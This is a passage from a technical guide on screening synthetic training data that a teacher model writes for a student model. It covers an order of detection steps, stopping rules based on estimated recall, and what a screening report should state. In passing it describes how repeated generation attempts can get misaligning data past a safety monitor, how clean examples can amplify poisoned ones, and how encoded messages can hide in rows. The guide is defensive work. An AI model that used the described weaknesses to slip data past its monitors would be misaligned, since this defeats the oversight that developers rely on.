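This can happen without anyone intending it, including when a developer rewrites the teacher's instructions until fewer rows fail, or trains the teacher with the filter's verdict as a reward. In each case, the process favours leaks that the filter can't detect. Someone can also do the same thing on purpose to get bad data through. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned if whoever writes it gets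 enough attempts.

The simplest protection is to limit the number of attempts and drop any prompt that reaches the limit. The developer should also keep one detector out of the loop, running it only on the finished dataset and never letting its results affect which rows the teacher writes. Once the developer uses those results to change the teacher's instructions, that detector is part of the loop and has to be replaced with a new one.

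### An order of work

The cheap tests usually come first, but some of the most useful steps come before any test.

1. Write down the protected content, the claim that the screening has to support, and what will happen to a flagged row.
2. Record which models wrote, rewrote, judged or selected the rows. Then search the source documents and the teacher's instructions for protected content and remove it.
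3. Set aside planted leaks of each kind and a sample of rows that people have found clean. Nobody should use these to tune the detectors.
4. Normalise the text of every row, after counting invisible characters and searching for known identifiers. Then run the keyword, exact and n-gram searches, and decode common formats such as Base64.
5. Search for reworded content by meaning and have a judge read the nearest rows. Check dates, names and exact figures against what the supposed author could have known. Neither test should depend on a flag from step 4.
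6. If a code is a serious possibility, shuffle the rows and have a trusted model rewrite or regenerate the responses, then repeat steps 4 and 5 on the new text.
7. Test the dataset as a whole for traits, by comparing it with control data and by training trial students.
8. Have people read a random sample of the rows that passed everything.

The trait tests come late because every deletion or rewrite changes the dataset being tested. They should also cover the other data the student will train on, because testing one dataset alone can mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples can make a model learn a hidden behaviour from poisoned examples that had little effect by themselves.

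### When to stop

A lack of new flags is a poor reason to stop, because a blind detector also produces none. Before starting, the developer should decide how many remaining leaks of each kind the claim can tolerate, and stop when a cautious estimate falls below that number. If the screening has found and confirmed F leaks and its recall is r, the estimated number remaining is

F × (1 − r) / r

Suppose the combined detectors found 90 leaks and caught 57 of 60 planted ones. That is a recall of 95 percent, which would mean about five leaks remain. But the result is also consistent with a recall of 86 percent, which would mean about 15 remain. A developer could stop here if 20 remaining leaks were tolerable, but not if the limit were 10.

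The formula fails when the screening finds nothing, because it then gives zero whatever the recall is. The developer can instead calculate how many leaks the screening could plausibly have missed. If each leak has a 20 percent chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of missing 13 leaks is 0.8^13, or about 5.5 percent, so 13 leaks could be present even though none were found. With a recall of 86 percent, the chance of missing a single leak is 14 percent, and the chance of missing two is only about 2 percent.

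Reading a random sample can't replace this estimate when leaks are rare. Showing that there are at most 10 leaks in a million rows would require reading about 300,000 rows without finding one. The sample is useful mainly for finding kinds of leak that nobody thought to plant.

Traits need a separate rule because there are no leaking rows to count. The developer can stop when students trained on the full dataset show the trait no more strongly than control students do, provided there are enough controls for a meaningful comparison.

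The developer should also cap the number of tuning rounds. Each time someone adjusts a detector after seeing which planted leaks it missed, those leaks become worse evidence of its recall, so the developer should plant new ones for the final measurement. If two or three rounds don't bring the estimate below the limit, another round will probably help less than changing the data. The developer can regenerate the rows from cleaner sources, choose another teacher, or make a more modest claim about the student.

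### What a screening report should state

A reader who has only the finished dataset can't reconstruct how it came about, so the report should state:

- what the protected content was and what counted as a leak, including the judge's full instructions
- the teacher's name and exact version, its base model, any further training it had, its system prompts, and who ran it
- whether the student shares the teacher's base model, and which other models rewrote, scored or selected the rows
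- the source documents, the date of the newest one, and any screening they went through before the teacher saw them
- each detector's version, threshold and n-gram length or number of neighbours, and whether it read every row or only those another detector had flagged
- how many rows each stage received and removed, separately for each teacher, and how many attempts the software made per prompt
- recall for each kind of leak, with an interval and a description of the planted leaks, and the false positive rate on real rows
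- how many students and controls the developer trained to look for traits, on how many rows, and what questions they answered
- which kinds of leak nobody tested for

The number of rejected rows belongs in the report because a high rejection rate is a warning about the teacher.

The conclusion should be no broader than the tests. No detector in the table can support the claim "The dataset is free of contamination." The tests can support a narrower claim: "We searched all 1,000,000 rows for 13-word matches with the benchmark. A judge then compared each benchmark question with the 100 nearest rows, and this search caught 57 of 60 new paraphrases we had planted. We did not test for encoded messages."
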